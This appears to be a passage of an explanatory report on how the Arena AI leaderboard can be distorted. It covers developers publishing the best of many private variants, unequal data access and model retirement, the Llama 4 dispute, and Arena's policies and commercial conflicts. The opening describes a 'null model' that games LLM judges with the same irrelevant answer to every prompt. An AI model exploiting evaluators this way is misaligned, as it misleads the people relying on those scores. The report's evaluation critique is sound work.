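If an LLM judge replaces the voters, a developer can exploit weaknesses beyond the judge's usual preferences for length and formatting. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, could achieve high win rates. It is unclear whether the newest judges still reward such answers, so an evaluator should include some worthless answers in each test and check that they lose.

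### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also raise its model's rank without dishonest votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants in Arena's main contests and Google had 10. Singh and several of the other researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

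If a company tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because the variants' scores differ by chance. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n Elo points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. On average, the higher of two scores is 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 27 is 2.0 standard errors above it.

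| Equal variants tested | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A weaker model can therefore overtake a stronger one. If 27 variants from company A all have a true score of 1,490, the best will score about 1,512 on average after 1,000 votes each. Company B's only model, with a true score of 1,500, will score 1,500 on average and tend to rank below it.

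Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. This criticism is fair, because the best of ten variants would gain 100 points only if the scores had a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the sampling error after 1,000 votes.

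Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the table's figure of 14 points, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes are ties. The effect is smaller than Singh and colleagues suggested, but larger than the seven-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

Real variants differ in quality, so testing several also helps a company find a better model. Suppose the true scores of ten variants vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. After 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant will score about 29 points above the average. About 19 of those points are real improvement and 10 are luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, which justifies private testing, but a competitor that tests only one variant misses both the real improvement and the luck.

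Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error overlap, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. The 38-point gap is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much companies gain by choosing between different versions.

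New votes gradually correct a lucky score. If a model's first 1,000 votes overstate its score by 22 points and remain in the calculation, the error falls to about seven points after 2,000 more votes and to two points after 9,000 more. The advantage is therefore largest around a model's release, when a high rank attracts the most attention.

### Access to data and the removal of models

Arena contests also give developers prompts from real users, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data. But Singh and colleagues' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is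 about which models count as open.

Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the smaller company Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It now weights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores, but developers whose models are shown less often still receive fewer prompts.

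Past prompts are useful partly because users repeat them. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data by training three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

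| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 205 Elo points. Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge can't establish how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to do better on Arena-like prompts without gaining general knowledge. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a critique of private evaluations, also warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

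Arena also treats models unequally when it removes them. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The removals covered 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Prompts also change over time, which is the larger problem for the ranking. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A multilingual model removed before this change would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

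Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among four models, with the type of task beginning to change halfway through. Retiring one model at that point moved two models above their proper rank and two below it. The researchers chose the models' strengths to demonstrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how large the effect is on Arena.

### The Llama 4 dispute and Arena's new rules

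In April 2025, users learned that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena differed from the one they could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the "experimental" version was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 contest results for public review, said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its policies.

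Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a public score before general release to confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena denied that it had secretly favoured large companies. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories during the period they studied and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true if private testing was open to all developers but some did not know about it.

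Arena has adopted some of the critics' recommendations but not the ones that would end selective publication.

| Recommendation of Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go to the developer, and unreleased variants stay off the leaderboard |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed limit |
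| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models because of age, price or availability |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with some adjustments |
| List every removed model | Public list of models retired from contests |

The main safeguard against lucky scores is a warning label. In May 2025, LMArena said it would mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, Arena has used the label "preliminary" for any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The new label covers more models, but the current policy requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove it and gives no number.

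### A company that ranks its customers

Arena sells evaluations to some of the companies whose models it ranks. When it raised $150 million in January 2026, its annualized revenue was $30 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That revenue had more than tripled by June, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

The investment research firm Sacra warns in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of commercial influence could damage trust in the leaderboard, which Arena's business depends on. Arena therefore has a reason to protect the ranking, but it also has a conflict of interest because the companies whose models it ranks provide much of its income. Neither Sacra nor Singh and colleagues present evidence that a payment has changed a score.

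Arena points to its published rules, changelog and open-source ranking code as safeguards. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. By April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company said only that it releases "a fraction of the data". With the code and a fraction of the votes, outsiders can check how votes become scores, but they can't reproduce the full leaderboard or check which votes Arena excluded.
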